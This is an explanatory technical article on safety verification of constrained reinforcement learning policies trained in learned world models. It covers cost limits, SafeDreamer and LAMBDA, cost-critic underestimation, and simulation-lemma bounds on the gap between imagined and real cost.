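# Safety Verification of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policies with Learned Dynamics Models

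## Cost limits, learned models and what verification means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent, which might control a robot or a car, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to collect more reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the designer assigns to unsafe events such as collisions or excessive speed. The agent must then collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a fixed limit.

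Real trials are slow and expensive, and a partly trained agent can do damage in them. Many agents therefore train inside a learned model of their environment, and engineers increasingly test the finished policy there too. Safety verification means trying to establish, before deployment, that the policy will stay within its cost limit. Whether simulated runs can establish this depends on what the limit requires and whether it applies to the learned model or the real environment.

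### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formulation of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book as its origin. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Altman optimizes one objective and turns the others into inequalities that the controller must satisfy.

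A CMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. It also has a distribution of starting states, a reward function r, a nonnegative cost function c and a cost limit d. For an episode of T steps, the task is to find a policy π that solves

maximize E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

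Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and each sum runs over the whole episode. E stands for the expected value, an average over the random starting state, the randomness of the environment and any randomness in the policy itself. C(π) is therefore what the policy costs per episode on average. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for unsafe events from the reward, but then enough reward would pay for any amount of harm. The separate limit blocks that trade once the average cost reaches d. (Training algorithms often enforce it with an adjustable price on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, and a cost critic, a network that estimates future cost.)

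*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of d = 25. In the running tasks, each step above a speed threshold adds a cost of 1, so the limit allows an average of 25 speeding steps per episode.

Many papers discount costs, so that a cost incurred t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its value, for some γ below 1. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the limit and the cost must then be on the same scale, since many tasks state their limit as an undiscounted sum. A policy that incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step reaches 25 over 1,000 steps, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is only about 2.5. Comparing discounted totals with a limit of 25 could therefore pass a policy that incurs about ten times the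 permitted cost.

### Four claims that share the word "safe"

Even with the scale settled, "the policy is safe" can mean several things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven mathematical formulations. For verification, four claims matter most:

1. Average cost under a limit. This is the CMDP constraint above, C(π) ≤ d.
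2. A bounded probability of violation per episode. The chance that an episode contains an unsafe event is at most some small number, say 1%.
3. No violation on any run. With probability 1, every episode stays within the limit or, in a stricter version, every single step does.
4. Safety during training. The limit holds for each policy that the agent tries out while it is still learning, as well as for the final one.

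A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still exceed that limit in individual episodes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, below the limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. The policy therefore satisfies the CMDP constraint but violates a requirement that no episode exceed the limit. It also violates any requirement that fewer than 10% of episodes exceed it.

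The gap also appears in trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and recorded the average cost of the worst ten. On one navigation task, policies trained with constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, which was within the limit, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. They also earned very little reward, so their low mean cost was not evidence of skill. The four other standard algorithms exceeded the mean limit on that task, so constrained policy optimization would have looked like the only success if mean cost alone had been reported.

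A CMDP constraint on the average number of unsafe steps per episode ensures that violations are rare only when its limit is very low. Wachi and colleagues bound the probability that an episode enters any unsafe state by the expected number of unsafe steps in it. A limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are free of violations. With a limit of 25, the bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

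A total also doesn't show when the cost occurs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. That may be acceptable if the cost represents wear on a motor, but the average is the wrong specification if a single event can kill someone.

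Safety during training is a separate requirement because it applies to a sequence of policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the expected cost at or below d for the policy of every episode n, from the first onward, although the agent does not yet know how its environment behaves. Many CMDP algorithms guarantee that the limit is met only after learning has converged. An agent that learns entirely in simulation can exceed the limit there without hurting anyone, so the main concern is its safety after deployment. If an agent continues to learn on a real machine, however, violations during training can cause harm. Because the requirement limits only the expected cost, an agent that satisfies it throughout training may still have individual episodes whose cost exceeds d.

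### World models and the central question

A world model is a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as a model that constructs an internal state from the history of observations and actions, then uses that state and a proposed action to predict a distribution over what comes next, including the reward and the safety cost. In a rollout, the model starts in some state, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from there. Every step after the first relies on the model's own predictions, so an early error can distort everything that follows.

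Some agents use these predictions to plan while they operate, comparing candidate actions before taking one. Others train on rollouts and may never use the model again. Engineers can also use a model purely to evaluate a policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such an evaluation depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and whether its simulated conditions cover those of actual operation. A world model is not very independent of a policy that trained in it, because any error in the model that the policy learned to exploit will still be there during the safety test.

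The same policy now has two expected costs. Its real cost, C(π), is the average it incurs in the true environment. Its imagined cost, written Ĉ(π), is the average it incurs in the world model's rollouts. The policy and the limit are the same in both cases, but the transitions differ, and if the model predicts costs as well as states, the charges may differ too. Verification by rollout therefore turns on one question:

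When does Ĉ(π) ≤ d imply C(π) ≤ d?

A policy that meets its cost limit in a learned model may still exceed it in the real environment, even if the model is right nearly all the time. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and the limit is 25. The model predicts every movement correctly but overlooks the hazard on 1% of steps, so it counts ten unsafe steps as safe. If the model predicts a cost of 20, the real cost is 30, which exceeds the limit.

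The model's errors are also likely to make actions look safer than they are, because an algorithm that searches for high reward at low predicted cost tends to favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang and colleagues point out. The internal state can also lose information needed for safety, since two histories can look the same for predicting reward yet differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches an obstacle that has passed out of view. The internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it.

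The implication can fail only if the model underestimates cost. A model that overestimates cost may lead engineers to reject a safe policy, but it will not lead them to accept an unsafe one. If the real cost exceeds the imagined cost by at most ε, then an imagined cost of d − ε or less is enough to keep the real cost within the limit d. Vignola and colleagues note that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics, for example that they differ from a known starting model by no more than a stated amount. In practice, the central question is therefore which assumption supplies the bound ε, and what evidence there is that the assumption holds for the machine in question.

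### Verification and validation

Engineers called the two halves of this problem validation and verification long before learned models arrived. In the usual short version, validation means checking whether we are building the right system, and verification means checking whether we are building it correctly. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), a blog post, reproduces this version from a list of questions and answers that its author drafted for NASA in the 1990s.

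NASA's handbook for models and simulations (2026) defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Applied to a learned policy, verification shows that the policy meets a specification, such as a cost limit, under a given model, while validation shows that the model and the specification fit the world in which the policy will operate.

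Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe model checking, which explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample. Falsification is weaker because it only searches for counterexamples. It is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that the specification holds. Sampled rollouts have the same limitation, although enough of them can support statistical claims.

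Even an exhaustive proof does not validate the model or the specification. A proof might show that a delivery robot in its world model always stops at least 20 centimeters from a pedestrian. If the training data contained no wet floors, the model may predict a shorter stopping distance than the robot will achieve on a rainy day, so the robot could hit someone even though the proof is correct. The specification can also be wrong. A cost function that penalizes contact with people but not dogs will permit a policy that runs over dogs, even if the model is accurate.

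NASA's handbook defines a model's domain of validation as the region of inputs over which the model's responses compare favorably with reference data, ideally from the real system. Outside that region, the model still produces outputs, but no comparison supports them. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because training changes the policy, which changes the states the agent visits. A model validated on data from a cautious policy may be outside its domain once the policy becomes faster.

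The handbook treats an AI model that predicts the behavior of a real system much like any other simulation. NASA asks for validation data that are independent of the training data, and for training data that include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Data on abnormal conditions are hard to get here because careful data collection often avoids the events that incur cost. According to Wang and colleagues, a simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit conditions under which the equations are valid. A learned simulator depends instead on assumptions about its data and about how well it generalizes, which are harder to state and check.

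### What violation-free trials show

The most direct check needs no model at all: run the policy in the real environment and count violations. Suppose n trials go by without one. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below this value. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

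| Trials without a violation | Violation rate ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

Ten demonstrations without a failure are compatible with a robot that fails one time in four. Showing that a robot is ten times safer takes about ten times as many trials, all without a failure. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates bounds from the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact bounds for any number of failures. At the looser confidence level of 90%, 100 trials without an unsafe outcome give an upper bound of 2.3% on the rate of unsafe outcomes. One unsafe outcome raises the bound to 3.8%, and five raise it to 9.1%.

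*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to reinforcement learning policies and states its main condition, which is that the episodes must be independent and come from the same distribution. *CORE-RL* meets this condition by resetting its simulator to a new random state for each episode. Real trials often don't meet it. For example, ten laps of one track on one dry afternoon are not ten independent samples of driving. Engineers also can't retrain the policy after a failure and still count the earlier successes, because a different policy produced them.

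This arithmetic bounds the probability of a violation per episode. It can also bound the average cost, but only if the cost of a single episode has a known maximum. In a 1,000-step running task where each speeding step has a cost of 1, an episode's cost cannot exceed 1,000, so the average cost is at most 1,000 times the violation rate. After 119 episodes without a violation, that bound falls below 25. No finite number of trials can show that a violation will never happen, and trials of a finished policy give no information about its training episodes.

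A world model makes a large n practical. A million rollouts without a violation may take an afternoon, and they lower the bound to about three in a million. But the bound applies only to the model. Suppose the floor is slippery on one real run in twenty, the robot has an accident whenever it is, and the model contains no slippery floors. The true violation rate is then 5%, even though all million rollouts are clean. Fifty-nine real trials would expose the problem with 95% probability, but more rollouts never would, because they all share the same model error. Applying the bound to the real robot requires a separate limit on how far the violation rates in the two environments can differ, and rollouts from the same model cannot supply it.

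## How a policy is trained against a cost limit inside a learned model

A policy trained in a world model may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and how much this distorts its imagined cost depends on the details of training. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm with all the usual parts. It adds a cost limit to DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns mostly from imagined experience. SafeDreamer's real environment is itself a simulator, the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, but the agent has to learn how the simulator behaves from experience, as a robot would in a physical room.

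### One training cycle

SafeDreamer starts with data from an agent that acts at random, and then repeats a cycle.

The method first fits the world model to the recorded episodes. At each step, an encoder compresses the observation, often a camera image, into a short code. A recurrent network combines the code and the chosen action with its memory of earlier steps. The code and the memory together form the model's internal state, from which three predictors estimate the observation, the reward and the cost. The recurrent network must also predict the next code before the next observation arrives, because the model receives no observations during imagined episodes. Training penalizes errors in all four predictions and pushes the encoder toward codes that are easy to predict. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) points out that without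 the cost predictor, nothing in training would push the model to keep information about cost in its internal state.

In the next step, called imagination, SafeDreamer takes states from the recorded episodes and lets the current policy act from each of them for 15 steps inside the model. The rollouts are short because the model's errors accumulate. The earlier *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) trained several models on the same data and adjusted the limit on rollout length according to how much their predictions differed.

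SafeDreamer then estimates the future reward and cost of the imagined states and updates its critics, the networks that make these estimates. The version that trains a policy this way also makes actions with high reward and low cost more likely and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to cost. Finally, the agent runs one real episode, adds it to the data, and repeats the cycle.

Most of the experience in such a cycle is imagined. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) reports that LAMBDA, a forerunner of SafeDreamer, uses about 12 million imagined steps per real episode of 1,000 steps. The policy therefore takes about 12,000 imagined steps, in which it could learn to exploit the model's errors, for each real step that could correct them.

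### Why cost has its own critic

Separate critics for reward and cost are useful because λ, the weight on cost, changes throughout training. As Shmueli and Shperberg note, both estimates stay valid when λ changes, whereas a single critic that estimated reward minus λ times cost would be out of date. Suppose an action leads to a future reward of 10 and a future cost of 8. Its net value is 6 when λ is 0.5 and 4.4 when λ is 0.7, and an agent with separate critics can calculate the new value by subtraction. The agent also needs a separate cost estimate to compare with the limit d, because a net value of 6 could come from a cost of 8 or 80, depending on the reward.

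The critic also covers what happens after the rollout ends. A 15-step rollout cannot contain a collision at step 40, so SafeDreamer works backward from the last imagined state and blends the model's predicted costs with the critic's estimates:

G(sₜ) = ĉ(sₜ) + γ[(1 − ρ)V(sₜ₊₁) + ρG(sₜ₊₁)]

At the last state, G equals V. ĉ is the predicted cost of the current step, V is the cost critic's estimate of all future cost, γ = 0.997 is the discount, and ρ = 0.95 sets how heavily the blend weights the rollout.

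In an example rollout of three states with no discount, the critic estimates a future cost of 3 from the second state and 4 from the third. The model predicts no cost at the first state and a collision, with a cost of 1, at the second. The target G is 4 at the third state, 1 + 4 = 5 at the second, and 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.9 at the first. Training the critic toward these targets moves its estimate for the second state from 3 toward 5.

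With γ = 0.997, if a policy incurs cost at a steady rate indefinitely, the first 15 steps account for less than 5% of its discounted total. The rest is estimated by the critic, V, and a 15-step rollout does not check that estimate directly.

Leaving the critic out doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues tested a planner without a critic that used the benchmark's own simulator as its model, so it had no model error. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon. It also compared only 150 candidate plans at a time, against SafeDreamer's 500, so the horizon may not be the whole explanation. LAMBDA also got considerably worse results when As and colleagues kept its world model but replaced its policy with a planner that had no critics.

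### Why estimated costs come out too low

Cost critics tend to underestimate because the policy seeks out their errors. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is off by 4, upward or downward with equal probability. The estimates are right on average. But training favors the action with the lowest estimate, and among ten actions at least one will almost certainly have an estimate of 6. The policy shifts toward that action, whose true cost is still 10. In general, for an estimate Q + ε whose error ε averages zero,

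E[ min (Q + ε) ] ≤ min Q

where the minimum runs over the available actions. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this inequality to cost critics and explain how the bias builds up: the estimate for one state serves as the training target for the states that lead to it.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in two standard algorithms with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low. This bias makes high-cost states look safe, so the policy enters them for the reward. In an extreme case described in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the cost estimate fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100.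 The remedy was a floor at zero, which removes negative values but would not correct an estimate of 5 when the true value is 50.

These measurements come from agents without a world model. SafeDreamer's critic learns from imagined rollouts, so its estimates contain the model's errors as well as its own. If the model fails to predict a hazard, even a critic that fits the rollouts perfectly will underestimate the cost.

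Errors of this size matter more in cost estimates than in a reward critic, which remains useful as long as it ranks actions in the right order. Wu and colleagues explain that cost estimates need to be more accurate because the algorithm compares them with an absolute limit. If the true cost is 27, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 23, the penalty on cost will fall when it should rise.

One remedy is to train several cost critics and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Estimates of 18, 20, 22 and 24 have a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. With a multiple of 2, the agent treats the cost as 25.5, which is over a limit of 25. Wu and colleagues use this upper estimate, as does *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) for agents that learn only from recorded data. The upper estimate guards against errors that make the critics' estimates differ. If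 all four critics learned from a model that contains no wet floors, their estimates may be close together and all wrong.

Gao and colleagues instead store recently visited unsafe states and add an extra cost near them. Adding the same constant everywhere worked less well, because the correction has to be largest near unsafe states. Raising the constant from 3 to 5 made violations more frequent.

### Setting the price of cost

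SafeDreamer turns the constrained problem into a single objective with the Lagrange multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0:  R̂(π) − λ(Ĉ(π) − d)

R̂(π) is the expected reward in the world model. When the cost exceeds d, a higher λ lowers the objective, so the minimization raises the price. When the cost is below d, the price falls, to zero if necessary. The simplest update after each cost measurement is

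λ ← max(0, λ + α × (cost − d))

with a small step size α. With d = 25, α = 0.01 and a starting price of 0.50, three episodes might go as follows.

| Episode cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 30 | +0.05 | 0.75 |
| 15 | −0.10 | 0.65 |

For example, a shortcut that adds 3 units of reward and 5 units of cost has a net value of 3 − 0.50 × 5 = 0.5 at the initial penalty weight, so training favors it. After the first update, the weight is 0.70 and the net value is 3 − 0.70 × 5 = −0.5, so training discourages it.

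In the second episode, the cost is falling, but the Lagrange multiplier still rises because the cost remains above the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this lag as the reason cost overshoots and oscillates during training. The standard multiplier update only accumulates past violations. They added terms for the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, as in a PID controller, which reduced the oscillations.

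A penalty weight that is too low or too high can produce a poor policy. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of agents in StarCraft, a combat game, on a battle of eight units against eight. The cost was the number of units the team lost, plus its survivors if any enemies remained at the end. With the weight fixed at 0, the average cost was 5.28 and the agents won 63% of battles. With a weight of 1, the average cost fell to 1.75 and they won 97%. With a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. A fixed weight can therefore work well, but only if someone finds a suitable value first.

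### Planning at every step or training in the background

SafeDreamer comes in versions that choose actions in two quite different ways. The planning versions search for a new plan before every action, using the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu published in 2018:

1. Draw 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution and simulate each one in the world model.
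2. Mark the sequences whose predicted cost is within the limit.
3. If there are enough of these, keep the ones with the highest predicted reward. If there are too few, keep the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, whether or not they meet the limit.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the sequences kept, and repeat for six rounds.

The agent then executes a single action and starts over. Each decision takes 45,000 model predictions. Papers before SafeDreamer also used this method inside learned models, for example *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

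Huang and colleagues check a 15-step plan against a whole-episode cost limit by multiplying its average predicted cost per step by the episode length. This makes the check very strict within those 15 steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, one predicted collision becomes an episode cost of about 67, far above the limit of 2 that they used for tasks with camera input. They set that limit above zero because the cost predictor returns small positive values even in safe states, so the planner would otherwise have rejected every plan. The check doesn't cover anything after step 15, so a plan that leads to an unavoidable collision at step 16 can pass with a predicted cost of zero.

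The background version trains a policy network in advance on imagined rollouts, as in the cycle above. The network then picks each action without a search, which is much faster than planning. Huang and colleagues found that the background version learned a precise way of pushing a box that the planners had trouble finding, while planning earned more reward among moving obstacles. The choice also changes what engineers have to verify. A planning agent still uses its world model after deployment, so a later update to the model can change the agent's behavior. A background policy is a fixed network that engineers can test against any model, including one it never trained in.

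### Imagined cost or real cost

Huang and colleagues' formal problem for SafeDreamer limits the imagined cost Ĉ(π) to at most d. Even a perfect solution would therefore not guarantee that C(π), the cost in the actual environment, stays within d.

Of the two versions that use a multiplier, the planning version sets it from real episodes, using the PID rule. The background version sets it from imagined cost, so if the model underestimates cost, this also lowers the multiplier that should correct for the error.

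In the background version, the imagined cost that training holds under the limit also differs from Ĉ(π), the average cost of complete episodes in the world model. It comes from 15-step rollouts that start in recorded states visited by earlier policies, with the critic estimating the cost after those steps. Huang and colleagues also sum the estimates along each rollout instead of averaging them, because the larger total brought the final cost closer to zero. This is a sensible way to make training cautious, but measuring Ĉ(π) still requires running the finished policy through full-length rollouts in the world model and averaging their total costs.

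Shmueli and Shperberg compared setting the penalty weight from imagined cost with setting it from real cost. Their algorithm, CA-MAMBA, extends SafeDreamer's cost prediction to teams of agents but sets the weight from real episodes. Imagined cost was too low in 17 of the 18 runs they examined. In the StarCraft battle, with a limit of zero, the weight reached only 0.22 when set from imagined cost, compared with 0.54 when set from real cost. Average casualties were 2.49 and 2.05 respectively, and neither version met the limit. The difference in weight is clear, but the difference in casualties is about as large as the variation between runs, and there were only three runs of each version.

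A more general argument also supports using real cost. If a Lagrange multiplier updated from real episodes settles at a steady value, the average real cost meets the limit, whatever the model's bias. But the multiplier may never settle, because it only sets how heavily cost counts in training, while the model still determines which actions appear costly. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case in which the cost predictor misses an unsafe action entirely. The multiplier then rises forever and the policy remains unsafe, because the unsafe action looks the same as a safe one in the model's imagined rollouts.

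A penalty weight on cost can also fail to enforce the limit because it rises too slowly or is capped. In CA-MAMBA, an episode that exceeds its cost limit by 20 raises the weight by only 0.0008, so many episodes may pass before the policy responds. SafeDreamer's planning version responds quickly but caps the weight at 0.1. With its published settings and a limit of 2, an episode cost of 3 reaches the cap, so a cost of 50 raises the weight no further.

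### LAMBDA and training on the most pessimistic model

LAMBDA, which As and colleagues published the year before SafeDreamer, accounts for uncertainty in its world model. It maintains a probability distribution over the model's weights, which it obtains with little computation by fitting a normal distribution to the weights that training passes through. For each recorded state, it draws, say, five models that all fit the data reasonably well and runs the same policy in each, starting from that state. It then keeps the highest of the five cost estimates and, separately, the highest reward estimate.

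Suppose five models predict that a policy's cost will be 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31, and the limit is 25. An agent that used the average, 19.6, would consider the policy safe. LAMBDA uses the highest estimate, 31, so it increases the penalty on cost. It also uses a high reward estimate, which encourages the agent to try actions whose benefits are still uncertain. The two estimates can come from different models, so the policy may be trained on a combination of cost and reward that no single model predicts. In tests by As and colleagues, LAMBDA found policies that were safer and performed better than those from a version that averaged over the models.

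Before LAMBDA, *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) evaluated each plan by its worst predicted cost, so a robot would avoid a route past a fire if a small prediction error could put it in the flames. LAMBDA extended this idea from single plans to a whole policy, using critics to estimate long-term outcomes.

The protection depends on the true dynamics being among the models that the distribution covers, an assumption As and colleagues state openly. Even then, the true environment may be worse than all five sampled models, so the highest estimate is not an upper bound. The models also learn from the same data, so they can share errors. Their predictions may differ where the data are thin, which makes LAMBDA more cautious, but when they share an error, the highest estimate is hardly more cautious than the average. Other pessimistic methods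 use error bounds instead of sampling, which allows proofs if the bounds are correct.

The basic design of LAMBDA and SafeDreamer has carried over to much larger models. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies it to robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. Its world model generates video of the predicted outcome of each short block of actions. The policy trains entirely on these predictions, with reward and cost kept separate and a Lagrangian to balance them. Prediction errors still accumulate from one block to the next, and training does not use the real episodes that CA-MAMBA relies on to set its Lagrange multiplier.

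## Mathematical bounds on the gap between imagined and real cost

Accepting a policy based on its imagined cost requires a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the imagined one. Theorists usually derive this bound from the error in a single predicted step. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while developing an algorithm for exploring an unknown environment.

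Kearns and Singh studied rewards in environments with a finite number of states, but the same argument applies to costs. They showed that if every reward and transition probability in the model is close enough to its true value, any policy earns almost the same total over T steps in the model as in reality. Halving the permitted error in that total requires about 16 times as many visits to each state, as does doubling the number of states with the same permitted error. The proof was meant to show that the required number of visits is finite. But a robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, and Kearns and Singh left environments with that many states to later work.

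### How a one-step error grows over a rollout

Suppose the same policy runs twice from the same starting state, once in the environment and once in the world model, and every step costs between 0 and 1. The model's transition error, ε_P, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event at the next step. If the model puts the chance of slipping at 2% when it is really 3%, the transition error is at least 0.01. The error in the predicted cost of a step is at most ε_c. The growth of the gap then follows in four steps:

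1. As long as the two runs are in the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε_P.
2. After t steps, the runs are still together with probability at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ. The probability that they have separated is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_P)ᵗ, which is never more than tε_P.
3. While the runs are together, their costs differ by at most ε_c per step. Once they separate, the costs can differ by as much as 1 per step.
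4. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most ε_c + tε_P. Adding this up over a rollout of H steps, from t = 0 to H − 1, gives

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ H ε_c + (H(H − 1)/2) ε_P

The transition term grows with the square of the rollout length because a wrong transition can affect every later step, whereas a wrong cost prediction affects the total only once. With discounting and no fixed end, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the length, and the bound becomes ε_c/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(1 − γ)². *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this squared factor as the reason some algorithms keep their rollouts below about ten steps.

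The approximation tε_P in step 2 is loose for long rollouts because it eventually exceeds 1, the maximum possible probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) keeps the exact expression instead. With γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01, the usual lemma allows a gap of 99 in a discounted total of at most 100, while their bound allows about 50. They also construct a pair of environments whose gap equals their bound, so tightening it would require further assumptions about the environment.

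### An exact decomposition of the gap

The simulation lemma assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. Shmueli and Shperberg start from the same argument but derive an equality, which shows which errors matter. For a given policy and a rollout of H steps that starts from the same distribution of states in both cases,

C(π) − Ĉ(π) = Σₜ γᵗ [ B_c(t) + γ B_V(t) ]

B_c(t) is the cost predictor's bias, the real cost of step t minus the predicted cost. B_V(t) is the bias in predicting the remaining cost. It equals the world model's estimate of the cost from the next state to the end of the rollout, averaged over the next states that the real system reaches, minus the same estimate averaged over the next states that the model predicts. Both biases are averages over the states and actions that occur at step t in the real system.

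For example, a robot takes two steps, with no discount. The first step has zero cost and leads to a wet patch with a real probability of 0.3, which the model estimates as 0.1. Otherwise, it leads to dry floor. A step on the wet patch has a real cost of 1 and a predicted cost of 0.6, while both costs are zero on dry floor. The real expected cost is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 and the imagined expected cost is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the gap is 0.24. The error in the transition probability contributes (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.12, and the error in the predicted cost contributes 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12.

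The proof uses runs that follow the real system for the first t steps and the world model for the rest. The expected cost of such a run is the imagined cost when t = 0 and the real cost when t = H. Going from t to t + 1 changes the expected cost by exactly γᵗ[B_c(t) + γB_V(t)], so the H changes add up to the gap between imagined and real cost.

Some errors therefore do no harm. If the model mispredicts the color of a wall and the color doesn't affect later costs, B_V is zero. Errors of opposite sign cancel, and errors in places the real robot never visits don't count. However, the places it visits depend on the policy, and the training data usually come from earlier policies. The 2022 survey describes a second version of the simulation lemma with an extra term that grows with the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data.

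The decomposition also explains why *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes error growth as linear in the horizon, while the survey describes it as quadratic. Each step contributes one pair of biases, so the biases add up linearly. But B_V can be as large as the transition error times the number of remaining steps, and summing this over the horizon gives quadratic growth. The *Note* adds that almost every method that learns from single steps accumulates error at least linearly, including many model-free methods. It suggests that world models do badly in practice because the one-step error is not small in the sense that the theory requires.

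For agents such as SafeDreamer and CA-MAMBA, which use a critic to estimate the cost beyond the end of a short rollout, Shmueli and Shperberg extend the equality by adding the critic's bias at the last state. After 14 steps with γ = 0.99, that bias has a weight of 0.87, so most of the critic's error would remain in the estimate even with a perfect world model.

### The margin in numbers

To turn the equality into a safety margin, Shmueli and Shperberg assume that at every step the cost predictor's average bias is at most ε_c and the average transition error is at most ε_P. These averages run over the states the real system visits, which is a weaker requirement than a bound at every state. For the 14-step rollouts in their experiments, with γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, the margin is

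13.1 ε_c + 83.2 ε_P

The discounted cost of 14 steps cannot exceed 13.1, so the gap between imagined and real cost cannot exceed 13.1 either. Once the transition error passes 0.16, the margin is larger than this maximum gap, and the bound is uninformative.

The bound stops being useful well before that. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows 0.025 per step, or about 0.33 over the discounted 14-step window, and the transition term alone reaches this at an error of 0.004. Lobel and Parr's tighter argument is still too loose. If the transition error were at most 0.16 at every state, it would give a margin of about 7.6 over the same window, 23 times the allowance. In teams the errors also add up. If the model predicts the next state of each of eight agents with an error of 0.02, the combined error can already reach 0.16, before counting any correlations between agents that the model ignores.

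Engineers who want to verify a whole episode face much larger multipliers. For 1,000 steps without discounting, the margin is

1,000 ε_c + 499,500 ε_P

With a limit of 25, a policy can have at most 25 of slack, and only if its imagined cost is zero. Even with a perfect cost predictor, certifying that policy requires a transition error below 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

This may look like an artifact of a pessimistic proof, but a simple environment produces almost exactly this gap. Suppose that at each step a robot has a probability of 0.00005 of getting wedged under a shelf, where it blocks an emergency exit and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. The world model correctly predicts the cost of being stuck but gives no probability to getting stuck. The transition error is 0.00005, the cost predictor is perfect and the imagined cost is zero. The real cost is

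Σₜ [1 − (1 − 0.00005)ᵗ] ≈ 24.6

where the sum runs over the 1,000 steps and each term is the probability that the robot is already stuck. Lobel and Parr's bound for episodes of fixed length gives the same 24.6, because the trap has the same structure as the example they use to show that their bound is tight. If the probability of getting stuck were 0.0001, the real cost would be 48, nearly twice the limit, and the imagined cost would still be zero.

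| Episode length | Chance of getting stuck | Imagined cost | Real cost | Bound from the simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0 | 24.6 | 25.0 |
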